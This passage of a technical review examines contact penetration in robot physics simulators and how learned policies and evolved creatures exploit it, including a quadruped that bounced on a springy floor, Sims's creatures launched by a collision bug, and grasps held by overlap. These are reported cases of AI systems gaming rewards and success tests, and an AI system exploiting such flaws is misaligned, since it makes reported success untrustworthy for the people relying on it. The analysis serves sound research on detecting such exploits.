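A lower limit on separation speed weakens the launch a policy can get from an overlap, but it also makes the overlap last longer. For example, a strong motor might force an overlap of 2 cm. Removing it in a single 5 ms step requires 4 m/s, and a robot that kept that speed after leaving the floor would rise about 80 cm. A limit of 1,000 m/s has no effect here. A limit of 1 m/s reduces the rise to about 5 cm, but the bodies then need at least four steps, or 20 ms, to separate. That is as long as one command from a policy that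 acts 50 times per second, so the policy can press again before the overlap has closed.

The cap limits only correction, not how far a motor can push one body into another while the sweeps produce less than the required force. More position iterations reduce this shortfall but add computing time for every robot at every step.

Tuning PhysX to match real contact used to be difficult. Acosta and colleagues left Isaac Gym out of their comparison with real impacts because at the time it didn't let users modify its compliance parameters, and without that option they found its accuracy on their data quite poor. Isaac Lab has since added contact stiffness and damping as material settings. Both default to zero, which makes contact rigid.

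### Bullet

Bullet began as an engine for computer graphics and animation, and roboticists adopted it mainly through PyBullet, its Python interface. It formulates rigid contact with Coulomb friction as a mixed linear complementarity problem, which it usually solves with projected Gauss-Seidel. This method sweeps through the contacts one at a time and, after each update, projects any forbidden force, such as a floor pulling on a foot, back to the nearest permitted value.

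Bullet's solver may reach its iteration limit before it converges. Acosta and colleagues point out that Bullet then relies on penetration correction to enforce the contact, which can make the simulation less robust. Drake and MuJoCo, by contrast, solve their own contact equations accurately at every step.

A stack of two boxes shows how much force can be missing. A heavy box of mass *M* lies on a light box of mass *m*, which lies on the floor. The solver alternates between the two contacts, and each sweep multiplies the remaining error by

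*M* / (*M* + *m*).

For two stacked bodies of equal mass, each solver sweep halves the error, so ten sweeps are enough. For a 10 kg box on a 0.1 kg plate, each sweep leaves 99% of the error. If the solver starts from zero force and stops after 50 sweeps, PyBullet's default limit, the computed force from the floor on the plate is still too small by about 60% of the box's weight. The stack sinks until correction and later time steps make up the difference.

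Simulators reduce this problem by starting each solve from the previous step's forces, which works well for a stationary stack. A landing or a sudden squeeze changes the forces within one step, so the old values are a poor starting guess just when a policy has most to gain from penetration. Le Lidec and colleagues tested an extreme mass ratio by placing a 1,000 kg cube on a 1 g cube. Solvers that treat one contact at a time failed to converge within 10,000 sweeps, while solvers that treat all contacts together converged.

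Bullet has two numbers for softening and correcting contacts. The error reduction parameter, ERP, is the correction fraction β of the previous section. Constraint force mixing, CFM, lets a contact give way in proportion to the force it carries. Together they describe a spring and damper. For a contact stiffness *k* and damping *c*, ERP follows from the formula already given for β, and

CFM = 1 / (*k*Δ*t* + *c*).

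ERP and CFM both depend on the time step, so changing the time step without adjusting them changes the simulated material. In Acosta and colleagues' experiment, Bullet best reproduced the cube tosses with a contact stiffness of 1,800 N/m and a damping of 27 N·s/m. At their 1,480 steps per second, those values give an ERP of 0.04. At PyBullet's default of 240 steps per second, the ERP must be 0.22 to simulate the same material.

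Bullet also offers the pseudo-velocity method that Catto recommends, under the name split impulse. In PyBullet, it works only for bodies in maximal coordinates, which describe each link of a robot as a separate body with its own position. Bullet now describes robots by their joint angles by default, so split impulse has no effect on a robot loaded in the usual way, even if the option is switched on.

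Gauss-Seidel, which solves one contact at a time, can produce another artefact. When several combinations of forces produce the same motion, it may return one in which the contact forces oppose each other. In Le Lidec and colleagues' test, friction forces at the corners of a stationary cube stretched it sideways and cancelled out. The cube's motion was unaffected, but force sensors on a real object might give different readings. A policy that receives contact forces as an input may therefore learn to rely on values that only the solver produces.

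If the four-sided friction limit allows a force of μ times the normal force along each of two perpendicular axes, it allows √2 times as much, or about 41% more, along the diagonal between them. Le Lidec and colleagues saw this bias divert a sliding cube from its straight path. A policy could get extra grip by pushing along a diagonal, even without penetration.

### Why penetration depths cannot be ranked

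Penetration depth depends mainly on settings, so a single depth figure for each engine is not a sound basis for choosing between them. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes the depth as "a property of the compliance someone chose, not of the engine". In MuJoCo, the resting box sinks 7.8 cm with the soft setting above, and 0.4 micrometres with the default time constant and the highest permitted impedance.

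Penetration depth also scales differently with load in MuJoCo than in a penalty-spring model. Under a 0.1 kg object, a penalty spring of 12,000 N/m allows 0.08 mm of penetration and a single MuJoCo contact at default settings allows 0.37 mm. Under a 10 kg object, the spring allows 8 mm and the MuJoCo contact still allows 0.37 mm. The two depths are equal at about 0.45 kg, so the mass of the test object determines which model shows less penetration.

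Even in models that aim at hard contact, penetration depth can depend on an object's mass. *A Unified Complementarity-based Approach for Rigid-Body Manipulation and Motion Prediction* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a contact model for planning robot motions, which requires the gap predicted for the end of a step to be non-negative. To help the solver, the model adds a small term, ε times the contact impulse, to that gap. An object at rest receives an impulse of *mg*Δ*t* in each step, so by the paper's equation it settles at a depth of ε*mg*Δ*t*. This depth grows with the mass, as on a spring, but also with the time step. In Bullet and PhysX, the depth also depends on the number of solver sweeps and the ratio of the masses.

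Nor can one compare the stiffness values that papers report. Acosta and colleagues fitted each engine to the same 550 cube tosses, at the same time step, with these results:

| | Stiffness | Friction coefficient | Position error (% of cube width) | Rotation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 10,800 N/m | 0.10 | 13.5 | 16.5° |
| MuJoCo | 3,300 N/(kg·m) | 0.22 | 25.1 | 21.7° |
| Bullet | 1,800 N/m | 0.36 | 14.9 | 16.5° |

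MuJoCo's stiffness is in different units, so it can't be compared directly with the other two, although its number lies between theirs. By the formulas above, a MuJoCo contact with that setting supports the 0.37 kg cube at rest about as stiffly as a spring of 11,000 N/m, which is almost the same as Drake's stiffness. If four corners share the cube's weight, it would rest 0.08 mm deep in Drake and 0.5 mm deep in Bullet. Drake and Bullet reproduced the tosses about equally well despite their sixfold difference in stiffness, so resting depth is also a poor indicator of which simulator predicts real impacts better.

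The fitted friction coefficients support the same conclusion. A tilt test on the real cube and table gave a coefficient of 0.18, but none of the three engines matched the real motion best at that value. The optimiser chose friction, stiffness and damping together, so an error in one can offset an error in another. A value fitted in one engine is therefore not a measurement of the material, and copying it into another engine may make the match worse.

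A fair comparison would use the same objects, loads, collision shapes and time step, and tune each engine to the same measurements or computing budget. For exploits, it should also include the forces that the robot's motors can apply, because how far a light fingertip sinks when a policy presses with full torque can't be predicted from how far a box sinks under its own weight.

### One framework, several engines

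Until recently, a framework's name was a good clue to its contact model. Policies from Isaac Gym were trained on PhysX, and policies from MuJoCo were trained on its own soft contacts. Isaac Gym long dominated research on robot hands, but the survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* found that newer NVIDIA frameworks are starting to replace it. Nine papers from 2025 used Isaac Gym and three used Isaac Lab or Isaac Sim. In the part of 2026 that the survey covers, the counts were two and four.

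Two policies trained in Isaac Lab may have learned under different contact laws, because Isaac Lab can use Newton as an alternative to PhysX. Newton is an open-source simulator that can run several physics engines, and the MuJoCo release announcement describes MuJoCo Warp as a central part of it. NVIDIA and Google DeepMind develop MuJoCo Warp, an implementation of MuJoCo for NVIDIA graphics processors. MuJoCo's *Changelog* (2026) records its official release in version 3.5.0, on February 12, 2026. A policy trained with PhysX learns with rigid contacts and a capped correction speed, while one trained with MuJoCo Warp learns with MuJoCo's compliant contacts and its lift during sliding.

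MuJoCo's contact model is also used elsewhere. MJX, the version of MuJoCo for the JAX machine-learning library, added Warp as an optional backend in 2025. According to Genesis' *Rigid constraint model*, Genesis, a separate simulator, follows MuJoCo's conventions for time constant and damping ratio. Genesis also scales stiffness by inverse inertia so that light and heavy bodies respond consistently. Policies trained in Genesis and MuJoCo therefore encounter more similar contacts than the simulators' different names suggest.

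Moving a task between engines requires translating its settings, which can change the physics. According to Newton's *MuJoCo Integration* page, Newton converts each shape's stiffness and damping to MuJoCo's time constant and damping ratio. If either value is zero or negative, it uses MuJoCo's defaults instead. Setting the damping to zero to get an elastic floor therefore produces a critically damped one that doesn't bounce. In MuJoCo itself, the direct format with zero damping would give a perfectly elastic collision.

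The same contact settings can produce different behavior in different versions of MuJoCo. Under an older definition in MuJoCo's documentation, contact force begins when the distance between surfaces falls below the margin minus a second setting, the gap. The current documentation defines the gap as an extra detection zone outside the margin, and force begins at the margin itself. If both settings are 1 cm, the surfaces have to meet before they push on each other under the old rule, but they start pushing when they are still 1 cm apart under the new one. If a policy walked on the floor in the older version, contact force would hold it above the floor in the newer one.

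## Gaits that bounce, vibrate or launch from penetration

The best-documented gait that depends on penetration comes from an experiment at ETH Zürich. Schwarke and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot with twelve joints under penalty contact, hard contact and a smoothed version of hard contact. They kept the task and learning algorithm the same, so the differences in how the robot moved came mainly from the contact model. The setups also differed in inertia, because the team added some to the robot's bodies to keep training stable under hard contact.

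### A quadruped that used its floor as a trampoline

The experiment used the learning algorithm short-horizon actor-critic (SHAC), which differentiates the simulator itself. SHAC calculates how a small change in a motor command would change the reward over the next few moments, and uses a learned estimate of the reward after that. Proximal policy optimization, the usual choice, instead tries random variations in the commands and reinforces those that score well. Penalty contact suits SHAC because the force grows smoothly with penetration depth. Under hard contact, the force jumps at the surface and its derivative is zero almost everywhere else, so the derivative gives no guidance on how to change the commands.

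The robot had to move forward at 1 m/s with its body level and 0.45 m above the ground. Episodes lasted up to ten seconds and ended early if the body dropped below 0.25 m. Schwarke and colleagues trained five policies with each contact model, using different random seeds. Training converged similarly under all the models, but penalty contact gave the highest reward and the largest average penetration depth. With penalty contact, the robot learned trampoline-like jumps on the springy ground, and Schwarke and colleagues attribute the extra reward to these jumps.

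The reward has no term for jumping, but jumping could still raise it, given the weights of the other terms. The speed term is worth up to 1 point per step and loses about 0.18 if the robot is 0.2 m/s too fast or too slow. Moving all twelve joints at 4 radians per second lowers the reward by about 0.19, while being 10 cm above the target height lowers it by only about 0.05. A robot in flight keeps its forward speed, and a floor that lifts the body saves the legs some work, so a bounce can easily make up for the small height penalty. The speed and height figures assume a minus sign that is missing from the published formulas, which as printed would reward the robot for missing its targets. Schwarke and colleagues do not break the reward down by term, so the source of the gain is unclear.

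The robot that soon fell in the replay under hard contact was running one of these bouncing policies. Schwarke and colleagues give no failure rate across the five seeds.

### How far low damping explains the bounce

At the experiment's stiffness of 12,000 N/m, critical damping would be 775 N·s/m per foot for the 50 kg robot in the earlier example and about 350 N·s/m for a 10 kg robot. The experiment used 3 N·s/m, less than 1% of either value. In a simple vertical landing on all four feet, this floor would return about 97% of the impact energy to the lighter robot and 99% to the heavier one.

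Stronger damping would have removed most of this rebound for a passive robot. At critical damping, the same contact law would return only 1/*e*², or about 14%, of the energy of a landing, even though it damps the foot only on the way in. But more damping might not have prevented the exploit, because the feet would still sink into the floor and a policy could still time its pushes to the slow give of the surface. Schwarke and colleagues report no run with higher damping, so their experiment cannot separate the effects of damping and softness.

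Neither setting is easy to change. With the simple update described earlier, a foot with 0.2 kg of freely moving mass and a damping coefficient of 775 N·s/m needs a time step below about 0.5 ms, compared with 8 ms for the spring alone. Schwarke and colleagues also found that they could not make the floor much stiffer, because the gradients SHAC relies on quickly grew and diverged. *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* describes a similar dilemma in MuJoCo and simulators like it, where stiff settings lead to incorrect gradients and softer ones greatly widen the gap between simulation and reality.

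Compliant contact doesn't always lead to this result, even with the same learning algorithm. *Open-DiffLoco* (2026) trained quadruped policies with SHAC in MJX, which uses MuJoCo's compliant contact model. The policies ran on a real robot, followed velocity commands in every direction and coped with uneven terrain and disturbances. MuJoCo's contacts are critically damped by default, which would remove most of the rebound. But the two projects also differ in their rewards and training setups, so the comparison cannot show that damping made the difference.

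The ETH experiment also does not show whether proximal policy optimization, the more common learning algorithm, would have found the same jumps. Schwarke and colleagues compared it with SHAC only under hard contact, where the two reached nearly the same reward.

### The bouncing policy and real hardware

The robot that fell was simulated, though later descriptions of the experiment can suggest otherwise. According to a caption in *DiffSim2Real*, gaits trained with soft contact "do not transfer to real hardware". The paper's text supports this only by citing the earlier simulation study, and it describes no hardware trial of such a gait. In the team's video, which appears in Tech Briefs' *Differentiable Contact Unlocks Real-World Locomotion Control*, the narrator says more precisely that the learned behaviours do not transfer to the more realistic hard-contact scenario.

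The team did run policies on a real quadruped, but those policies were trained with smoothed contact. *Learning Deployable Locomotion Control via Differentiable Simulation* (Schwarke, Klemm and colleagues, 2025) reports one such zero-shot transfer. The bouncing gait would probably fail on a hard floor, because no hard floor would return nearly all the energy of a landing, but none of these publications reports testing it on a robot.

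### Creatures that evolved to exploit contact

Researchers saw similar behaviour long before they trained robot policies on graphics processors. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of unexpected results from evolutionary algorithms, which score a population of candidate designs, copy the best ones with random changes and repeat. These algorithms need no gradients, so the accounts also show that a search can find contact exploits without differentiating the simulator.

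Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved the shapes of soft robots built from small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used short time steps only for robots with many cells, on the assumption that they were less stable. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells, which the simulator ran with longer steps. Their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected the collision, and the physics engine then pushed them up to correct the overlap. Each push added energy, and the robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground.

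The creatures could gain from a long time step only because their body plan determined that simulator setting. A policy that controls a fixed robot at a fixed time step can't change the setting, although it can still drive a foot faster or press it harder.

Cheney's team increased the damping during ground contact, raised the minimum size of a creature and changed the calculation of the time step to reduce penetration. The extra damping takes energy out of the rebound, while the other two changes limit how deep a cell can sink. Lehman and colleagues do not report how well each change would have worked alone.

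In the 1990s Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks that controlled the torque at each joint. When he selected them for jumping, some evolved to exploit an error in the code for collision detection and response. If they struck two of their own corners together in a certain way, the error threw them into the air.

In correct physics, this collision could not lift a creature by itself. Two parts of one body push on each other with equal and opposite forces, which leave the motion of its centre of mass unchanged. Either the error broke that balance, or it drove the parts together or apart so hard that one of them pushed off the ground. Lehman and colleagues don't identify the force, so it may or may not have been a penetration correction. They don't describe Sims's patch either, but after he applied it, the creatures evolved ways of moving that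 obeyed the simulated laws of physics.

Some other behaviours in the collection look similar but have different causes. When Sims rewarded average speed over the ground, creatures grew tall and fell over, and some turned somersaults to travel further. Solid bodies would fall in the same way, so this exploited the scoring rule and not the contact model. To prevent this, Sims let each creature settle before scoring began. When Sims selected for swimming, creatures gained speed by twitching small body parts, which exploited errors in the integrator. During development of the video game NERO, simulated robots learned to wiggle up vertical walls because of a bug in the game engine. Penetration may have contributed to that bug, but the published account is too brief to tell.

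### Recent reports from robot simulators

Clear cases from MuJoCo, Isaac and Bullet are harder to find. Papers from 2025 and 2026 do report contact artefacts in these simulators, but an artefact is an exploit only if the policy earns reward from it. For example, *A Framework for Deploying Learning-based Quadruped Loco-Manipulation* (2025) tested learned controllers for a four-legged robot with an arm in more than one simulator. Isaac Gym made the motion oscillate. Motion in MuJoCo was smoother, but the feet drifted at the default friction setting, which fits the slow slip that MuJoCo's softened friction allows. The controllers also worked on a real Unitree B1 robot with a Z1 arm, although extreme body poses caused problems. This suggests that the gaits did not depend on either artefact.

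*DiffSim2Real* mentions an earlier policy, the first to learn locomotion entirely in a differentiable simulator, that produced undesirable behaviours such as front flips. The paper does not link the flips to penetration and gives too little detail to identify their cause.

The few published cases are weak evidence of how often such gaits occur. Lehman and colleagues observe that researchers usually respond to these surprises by fixing the bug and continuing with the intended experiment, so most examples circulate only by word of mouth. Their call for accounts brought in 90 submissions. A robotics team that sees its robot bounce in an early training run has the same incentive to change a setting and publish only the gait that works.

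### Ground that is soft on purpose

Engineers sometimes want a simulated robot's feet to sink because the real robot will walk on foam, grass or sand. The gait is useful if the real ground supports and resists the foot as the simulated ground did. The springy floor in the ETH experiment would be a poor model even of soft ground, unless the robot was meant to walk on something close to an ideal trampoline.

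In *Robust Humanoid Walking on Compliant and Uneven Terrain with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Morisawa and colleagues (2025) trained a life-sized humanoid, HRP-5P, to walk on soft and uneven ground without cameras. They first trained a policy in MuJoCo on a flat, rigid floor. In a second phase, they changed the softness of the contact at each foot about every half second, choosing time constants between 0.02 and 0.4 seconds, and added bumps up to 4 cm high.

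The actual range of softness may have been narrower. Singh and colleagues applied the setting to the feet because the shape of the floor kept changing. If the floor kept MuJoCo's default, the engine would have averaged the two settings, reducing the longest time constant from 0.4 to 0.21 seconds. They chose the range by trial and error, watching how the simulated feet behaved, so it isn't based on measurements of any material.

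Two features of this set-up give a policy little incentive to bounce. The time constant is the only contact setting that Singh and colleagues describe changing, so even the softest contact probably kept MuJoCo's critical damping. The reward also ties the robot to a two-second gait cycle, through terms for foot force and foot speed that make up 45% of the total weight. A robot that bounced at the floor's natural frequency would find that cycle hard to match.

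Singh and colleagues tested on a real robot how the ground used in training affects a policy's walking. A policy fine-tuned only on rigid bumps could step over obstacles 3.5 cm high, but on a soft mat it failed within a few steps in all five trials. Another policy, fine-tuned with the time constant fixed at 0.4 seconds, handled both the obstacles and the mat, but on a hard, flat floor it struggled to walk and made unnecessary ankle twists that Singh and colleagues considered dangerous. The policy trained with varying softness performed best. It succeeded in six of nine indoor trials, then walked about 25 m along a paved street and 30 m across a lawn without falling.

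The fixed-softness policy is the closest hardware counterpart to the ETH replay, because it used a gait adapted to soft contact on a rigid floor. The evidence is limited, since Singh and colleagues ran only one trial with this policy, do not report a fall, and had started its training from a policy trained on a rigid floor. Even so, its behaviour suggests that a gait that is useful on the ground it was trained for can depend on softness that a hard floor lacks. Varying the softness during training reduces that dependence, because a habit that works at only one setting loses reward at the others.

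When Singh and colleagues' simulated terrain moved, it could rise into a foot that was carrying weight and thrust the robot upward. They reduced this problem by keeping the terrain still while both feet were on the ground, but a robot standing on one foot could still be pushed. They don't report that the policy exploited these pushes, and it had little chance to prepare for them because it had no cameras and the terrain moved at random times, about every five seconds on average. In a separate simulation test of a policy that could alter its stepping rhythm, they saw a sharp peak in ground force, which they attributed to contact penetration.

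Simulating sand or lunar soil requires a different contact law. Vyas (2026), in *Locomotion analysis of a quadruped interacting with the lunar granular surface*, trained a 13.5 kg four-legged robot in RaiSim with a force model that other researchers had derived by pushing a plate through granular materials. The pressure on each part of the foot grows with depth and depends on that part's angle and direction of motion. The soil resists the foot as it sinks and, less strongly, as it pulls out. A sinking foot therefore loses energy to the soil, whereas a penalty spring would return it.

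With the learned policy, the robot took wide strides on rigid ground. On simulated soil it took shorter strides and kept its feet on the ground for more of each gait cycle, which limited slipping. At 0.2 m/s, it used about 43 J per metre on soil and 36 J on rigid ground. At 0.4 m/s, it used about 25 J per metre on both, so the results support higher energy use on soil only at the slower speed.

These figures come from simulation alone, and the simulated soil may have been too stiff. Vyas scaled measurements for poppy seeds to lunar gravity and to the density of an artificial lunar soil. The conversion from N/cm³ to N/m³ multiplies by 10⁸ instead of 10⁶. If the rest of the simulation used standard units, the soil was about a hundred times stiffer than the measured force law implies. No one has tested whether the shorter strides would help on real lunar soil, or even on sand.

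On steep ground, the soil model also sometimes produced abnormally large contact forces that threw the robot into the air, even though Vyas ran this simulation at 800 steps per second, twice the rate used for rigid contact. The launches disrupted training and drove the policy away from a workable gait, so Vyas kept mostly to gentle slopes. They were a fault in the contact model rather than an exploit, because the policy was rewarded for following a commanded velocity, which the robot could not do in the air. Training might have reinforced the launches if it had rewarded jumping height, as in Sims's experiment.

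## Grasps and pushes that work by penetrating the object

Penetration is harder to notice in grasping than in locomotion. A four-legged robot that bounces as if on a trampoline looks wrong on video, but a fingertip that sinks several millimetres into a mug hides the overlap, and the mug rises as it would in a valid grasp. Hand contacts are also harder for the contact solver to resolve, so they often leave more overlap for a policy to exploit.

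### Why hands are harder to simulate than feet

Errors in simulated contact matter less for walking than for grasping. A walking robot makes and breaks a few contacts at a time with ground that barely moves, while a hand keeps many contacts closed at once, most of them close to slipping, on an object that usually weighs far less than the hand and arm. When Le Lidec and colleagues compared contact models on a simulated four-legged robot, the choice of model hardly affected how well the robot kept its target speed on flat ground, and differences appeared only on rough, slippery terrain.

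Contact in MuJoCo is softer when the object is light, because softness scales with the sum of the two bodies' inverse inertias. The fingertip in the earlier example, with an effective mass of 0.1 kg, sank 4 mm into a fixed wall under a force of 20 N. Under the same force and at the default settings, it sinks 8 mm into an object that also weighs 0.1 kg. Two such fingertips squeezing a 3 cm block from opposite sides would sink a total of 16 mm into it. A weaker grip or more contact points per finger would reduce the depth.

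In PhysX and Bullet, a light object slows the solver's convergence. Suppose two arms, each with an effective mass *M* of 5 kg at the hand, press a box of mass *m* = 0.1 kg between them. By the same reasoning as for the stacked boxes, each plain Gauss-Seidel sweep leaves (*M*/(*M* + *m*))², or about 96%, of the error in the squeezing force. If the solver starts from zero force, ten sweeps still leave two-thirds of the error, so the hands sink into the box.

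Erez and colleagues tested a grasp in a 2015 comparison of physics engines, which *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* summarises. They built a simulated arm with 35 degrees of freedom, modelled on the five-fingered Shadow Hand, and closed it around a capsule using fixed springs and dampers instead of a controller. They then found the longest time step at which the hand still held the capsule in each of four engines. These limits ranged from tens of microseconds to milliseconds, a factor of about 500, and MuJoCo allowed the longest step.

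Erez and colleagues disclosed that they had written MuJoCo, and they called it an open question whether tuning could make the gaming engines perform better on this model. The model used only hinge joints, spheres and capsules, without the detailed meshes of most hand simulations, and the engines have changed since 2015, so the test is better evidence of how hard it is for a solver to simulate a grasp than of which engine to choose today.

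In that test, a time step that was too long made the hand lose the capsule. Numerical errors can make a hand either drop an object or hold it, but a reward for holding the object favours only the errors that help the hand hold it.

#### Forces that nobody applied

A hand usually touches an object at more points than it needs to hold it, so many combinations of contact forces produce the same motion. The combinations differ in their internal forces, which push or pull on the object but cancel each other out. In an ordinary grip, for example, the internal force comes from two fingers pressing towards each other, and the motors determine how hard they press.

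If the fingers are locked in place and only just touch the object, a rigid contact model doesn't determine how hard they grip it. The laws of rigid contact allow an object between two fixed plates to fall with no force on its sides. They also allow the solver to return a squeeze strong enough for friction to hold the object up.

The friction forces that stretched a stationary cube in Le Lidec and colleagues' test are also internal forces, which the researchers call jamming forces. With projected Gauss-Seidel, these forces disappeared once the cube started to slide, but with RaiSim's method they persisted. A solver that treated all the contacts together avoided them even while the cube was stationary.

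Jamming forces probably occur in simulated hands too, because they arise when there are many sticking contacts, as there are in a grasp. But the jamming forces in the test didn't change the cube's motion, so the test doesn't show that they can hold up an object.

The risk is clearer when the reward depends on contact force. *D-Grasp* (2021), a method that trains a simulated human hand to pick up objects in RaiSim, rewards force at the intended contact points. It caps this reward in proportion to the object's weight, which also limits how much a policy could gain from spurious force.

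### How overlap can hold or move an object

When a hand closes slowly around an object, deeper penetration does not by itself strengthen the grip. At rest, the contact force on each finger balances the force from its motors, however far the finger has sunk in. Overlap can strengthen the grip if it exists before the motors do any work, for example when a test begins with the fingertips already inside the object. The contact solver pushes the fingertips out while the position controllers, which act like springs, push the joints back toward their starting angles, so the hand squeezes the object without being commanded to.

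In *Bimanual Grasp Synthesis for Dexterous Robot Hands*, Shao and Xiao (2024) tested two-handed grasps in Isaac Gym using position controllers of this kind with a stiffness of 1,000. If that value is in newton-metres per radian and no torque limit applies, a fingertip 10 cm from the joint pushes with a force of 100 N when it is 1 mm from its target. Even a small initial overlap could therefore produce a very strong grip. A success test that checks only whether the object stays up would record this as a firm grasp. To detect the excess force, one would have to compare the contact forces with what the real hand's motors can deliver.

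An object can also get stuck without a strong squeeze. If the rim of a bowl passes through several finger segments, one segment may push it up, another down and a third sideways, so that the bowl can't come free in any direction. This would probably pass a success test as an excellent grasp because the bowl doesn't fall or slip, but measuring the overlapping volume would reveal the penetration.

Overlap can also let a policy push an object through a wall, a table or a finger. At MuJoCo's default settings, a force of 12.5 N on a single contact is enough to press a 50 g object to the middle of a fixed wall 10 mm thick, where the contact force can reverse as it did for the fingertip in the plate. If a test only checks that the object ends up near its target, it will count a run as a success even when the object passed through another body, so the test also has to check for overlap during the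 run.

### Grasps synthesised as static poses

Much of the evidence on penetration in grasps comes from static poses rather than learned policies. Grasp synthesis searches for a hand pose that should hold a given object. A simulator then closes the hand in that pose and tests whether the object stays in place. The hand doesn't react if the object starts to slip. Overlap in such a pose is an error in the search, or in the recording if the pose comes from a person, and not something a policy learned to exploit. But if researchers keep only the poses that pass the simulated test, they may select for overlap that holds objects, and then train a model on those poses.

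#### Objects caught inside the hand

*D-Grasp* compares its learned policy with static human grasps from motion capture. In the simplest baseline, position controllers held the recorded pose in RaiSim, and a grasp succeeded if the object didn't fall for five seconds. Another baseline first corrected the pose by moving points on the fingers to the nearest points on the object's surface. This raised the average success rate on test grasps from 35% to 50%, but also the average overlap between hand and object from 4.4 to 9.7 cm³. The overlap may have grown because the points mark joints inside the fingers, so placing one on the surface pushes part of the finger into the object.

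For a bowl, the correction raised success from 50% to 100%, while the overlap grew from 5.8 to 13.4 cm³, about the volume of a 2.4 cm cube. The paper's appendix lists this bowl and a bottle of bleach cleanser as examples of objects that "can become entangled within the hand mesh" and so cannot fall. It recommends always interpreting success rates together with the other measurements.

More overlap didn't always raise the success rate. For a pitcher, the correction raised the overlap from 7.8 to 25.5 cm³, the largest in the comparison, but success stayed at 50%. For a large can, the overlap more than doubled and success stayed at 17%. In a separate test with poses estimated from photographs, every grasp of a sugar box failed despite an average overlap of 17.7 cm³. So whether overlap traps an object seems to depend on the object's shape and where the fingers enter it.

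The bowl result is also weaker evidence than it appears from the figures. The correction closes gaps where a recorded finger had stopped short of the object, so part of the improvement may come from better contact. Judging by the size of the training set, there were only about six test grasps per object on average. The appendix gives a plausible explanation for the high success rates, but the researchers didn't test it by repeating the grasps without the overlap.

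#### Two tests of two-handed grasps

Shao and Xiao's method, BimanGrasp, searches for poses in which two Shadow Hands hold a large object. The search minimises a score that penalises unstable grasps and overlap between hand and object, between the two hands and within each hand. To pass the simulated test, a grasp had to hold the object for two seconds in each of six trials with different gravity directions, and keep total penetration at or below 1.5 mm. For objects scaled to 20 cm, 54% of the grasps passed. Shao and Xiao found that penetration remained the main cause of failure, partly because the search sometimes got stuck with a hand inside the object.

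Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *BiDexGrasp*, used the same method as a baseline in MuJoCo and measured about half the success rate, with much deeper penetration. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes this as a re-run of identical grasps. In fact, Lin and colleagues generated new grasps for other objects, and the two tests differed in most of their settings:

| | Shao and Xiao | Lin and colleagues |
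|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Isaac Gym | MuJoCo |
| Object size | 20 cm | 30 to 80 cm |
| Stated object density | 2,500 kg/m³ | 2.5 kg/m³ |
| Friction coefficient | 3 | 0.6 |
| Success requires | Holding the object in six trials, with at most 1.5 mm of total penetration | Resisting disturbances in six directions |
| Success rate | 54.0% | 26.8% and 30.2% on two object sets |
| Penetration depth | At most 1.5 mm in total for a successful grasp | 15.2 mm and 8.7 mm |

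The lower friction probably explains only part of the drop. A friction coefficient of 3 is very generous, because each newton of squeeze can support up to 3 N of load at a contact, compared with 0.6 N in Lin and colleagues' test. But when Shao and Xiao lowered the coefficient to 0.5 in Isaac Gym, 45% of the grasps still passed. Object size may matter more, since success rates fell as objects grew in Shao and Xiao's tests. The comparison therefore doesn't show that grasps that passed in Isaac Gym would have failed in MuJoCo because of the simulator itself.

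On one object set, the penetration depth was about ten times Shao and Xiao's limit, even though their search penalises overlap. Without a separate depth check, a method like this can produce many poses that no solid hand could take.

#### When a pose inside the object is harmless

A target pose inside the object can be legitimate. Lin and colleagues use one to make a hand squeeze. The hand first moves to a pose about 1 cm short of contact, then towards a target the same distance beyond the planned grasp. A solid object stops the fingers before they reach the target, so the controllers keep pressing them against it. A simulated grasp is suspect only when the fingers actually move into the object.

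Lin and colleagues also trained a model that generates grasps for unfamiliar objects. Its grasps had a penetration depth of 1.53 cm, about the same as the BimanGrasp baseline's. They succeeded in 67% of simulated tests and in 75% of 260 trials on real robots with 30 objects. The researchers adapted the poses from the Shadow Hand to the real robots' hands, so the fingers' target positions weren't exactly the same. The result still suggests that many of the grasps didn't depend on penetration.

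In the same simulated comparison, the methods with deeper penetration succeeded less often. One earlier method had a penetration depth of 3.29 cm and succeeded 15% of the time, while another had a depth of 2.24 cm and succeeded 42% of the time. The methods also differ in other ways, so depth may not have caused the failures. But when a finger is deep inside an object, the solver has to push them apart, which can throw the object out of the hand. Overlap helps a grasp only if the forces that remove it happen to keep the object in place.

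### Grasping policies that react

A closed-loop policy adjusts the hand during the grasp in response to new observations. Training can therefore reinforce a useful overlap between the hand and the object over many attempts, which can't happen with a static pose. Published evidence on whether such policies rely on penetration is limited, and some of it suggests that they don't.

*D-Grasp*'s learned policy succeeded on 63% of the test grasps, more than either static baseline, with an average overlap between hand and object of only 1.8 cm³. On the bowl, it succeeded only half as often as the corrected static pose, with about an eighth of the overlap. So the policy's overall advantage doesn't seem to come from the hand penetrating the object.

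The paper reports no penetration inside RaiSim. The 1.8 cm³ comes from a separate measurement at the end of the grasping phase, using a detailed hand model and high-resolution object meshes. The simulator used simplified collision shapes because they made training about ten times faster. A visible finger can therefore reach into a visible object even when their collision shapes only touch. Simplified shapes can also stop a finger too early. For example, a single convex shape for a mug fills the opening, so a finger that should fit inside stops in mid-air.

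#### Reaching through the table

A less prominent experiment in *D-Grasp* comes closer to a penetration exploit. The researchers also trained the policy with grasps from software that ignores the table, so some of the grasps required the hand to approach from below. For these, they used a collision filter that let the hand pass through the table.

The policy then picked up thin objects much more often. With grasps recorded from people and a solid table, it succeeded on 13% of test grasps for scissors and 0% for a large marker. With the generated grasps and no contact between hand and table, it succeeded on 60% for scissors and 50% for the marker. According to the appendix, part of the improvement came from the missing contact. The target grasps also changed, so the experiment doesn't isolate that effect.

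This behaviour counts as a penetration exploit to the extent that the policy needed to pass through the table, since a solid table would block it. The researchers deliberately switched off the contact and reported doing so. Their success test couldn't show whether the policy needed to pass through the table, because the test began only after the simulator had removed it.

#### A handover through the giver's hand

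*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes a simulated handover study by Frau-Alfaro and colleagues in which the simulator sometimes failed to resolve collisions and the object clipped through the giver's hand. The giver's robot hand held the object without moving for the whole episode, while a learned policy controlled the hand that had to take it. The total success rate reported for 100 episodes with a short prism was 94%, including runs with this clipping.

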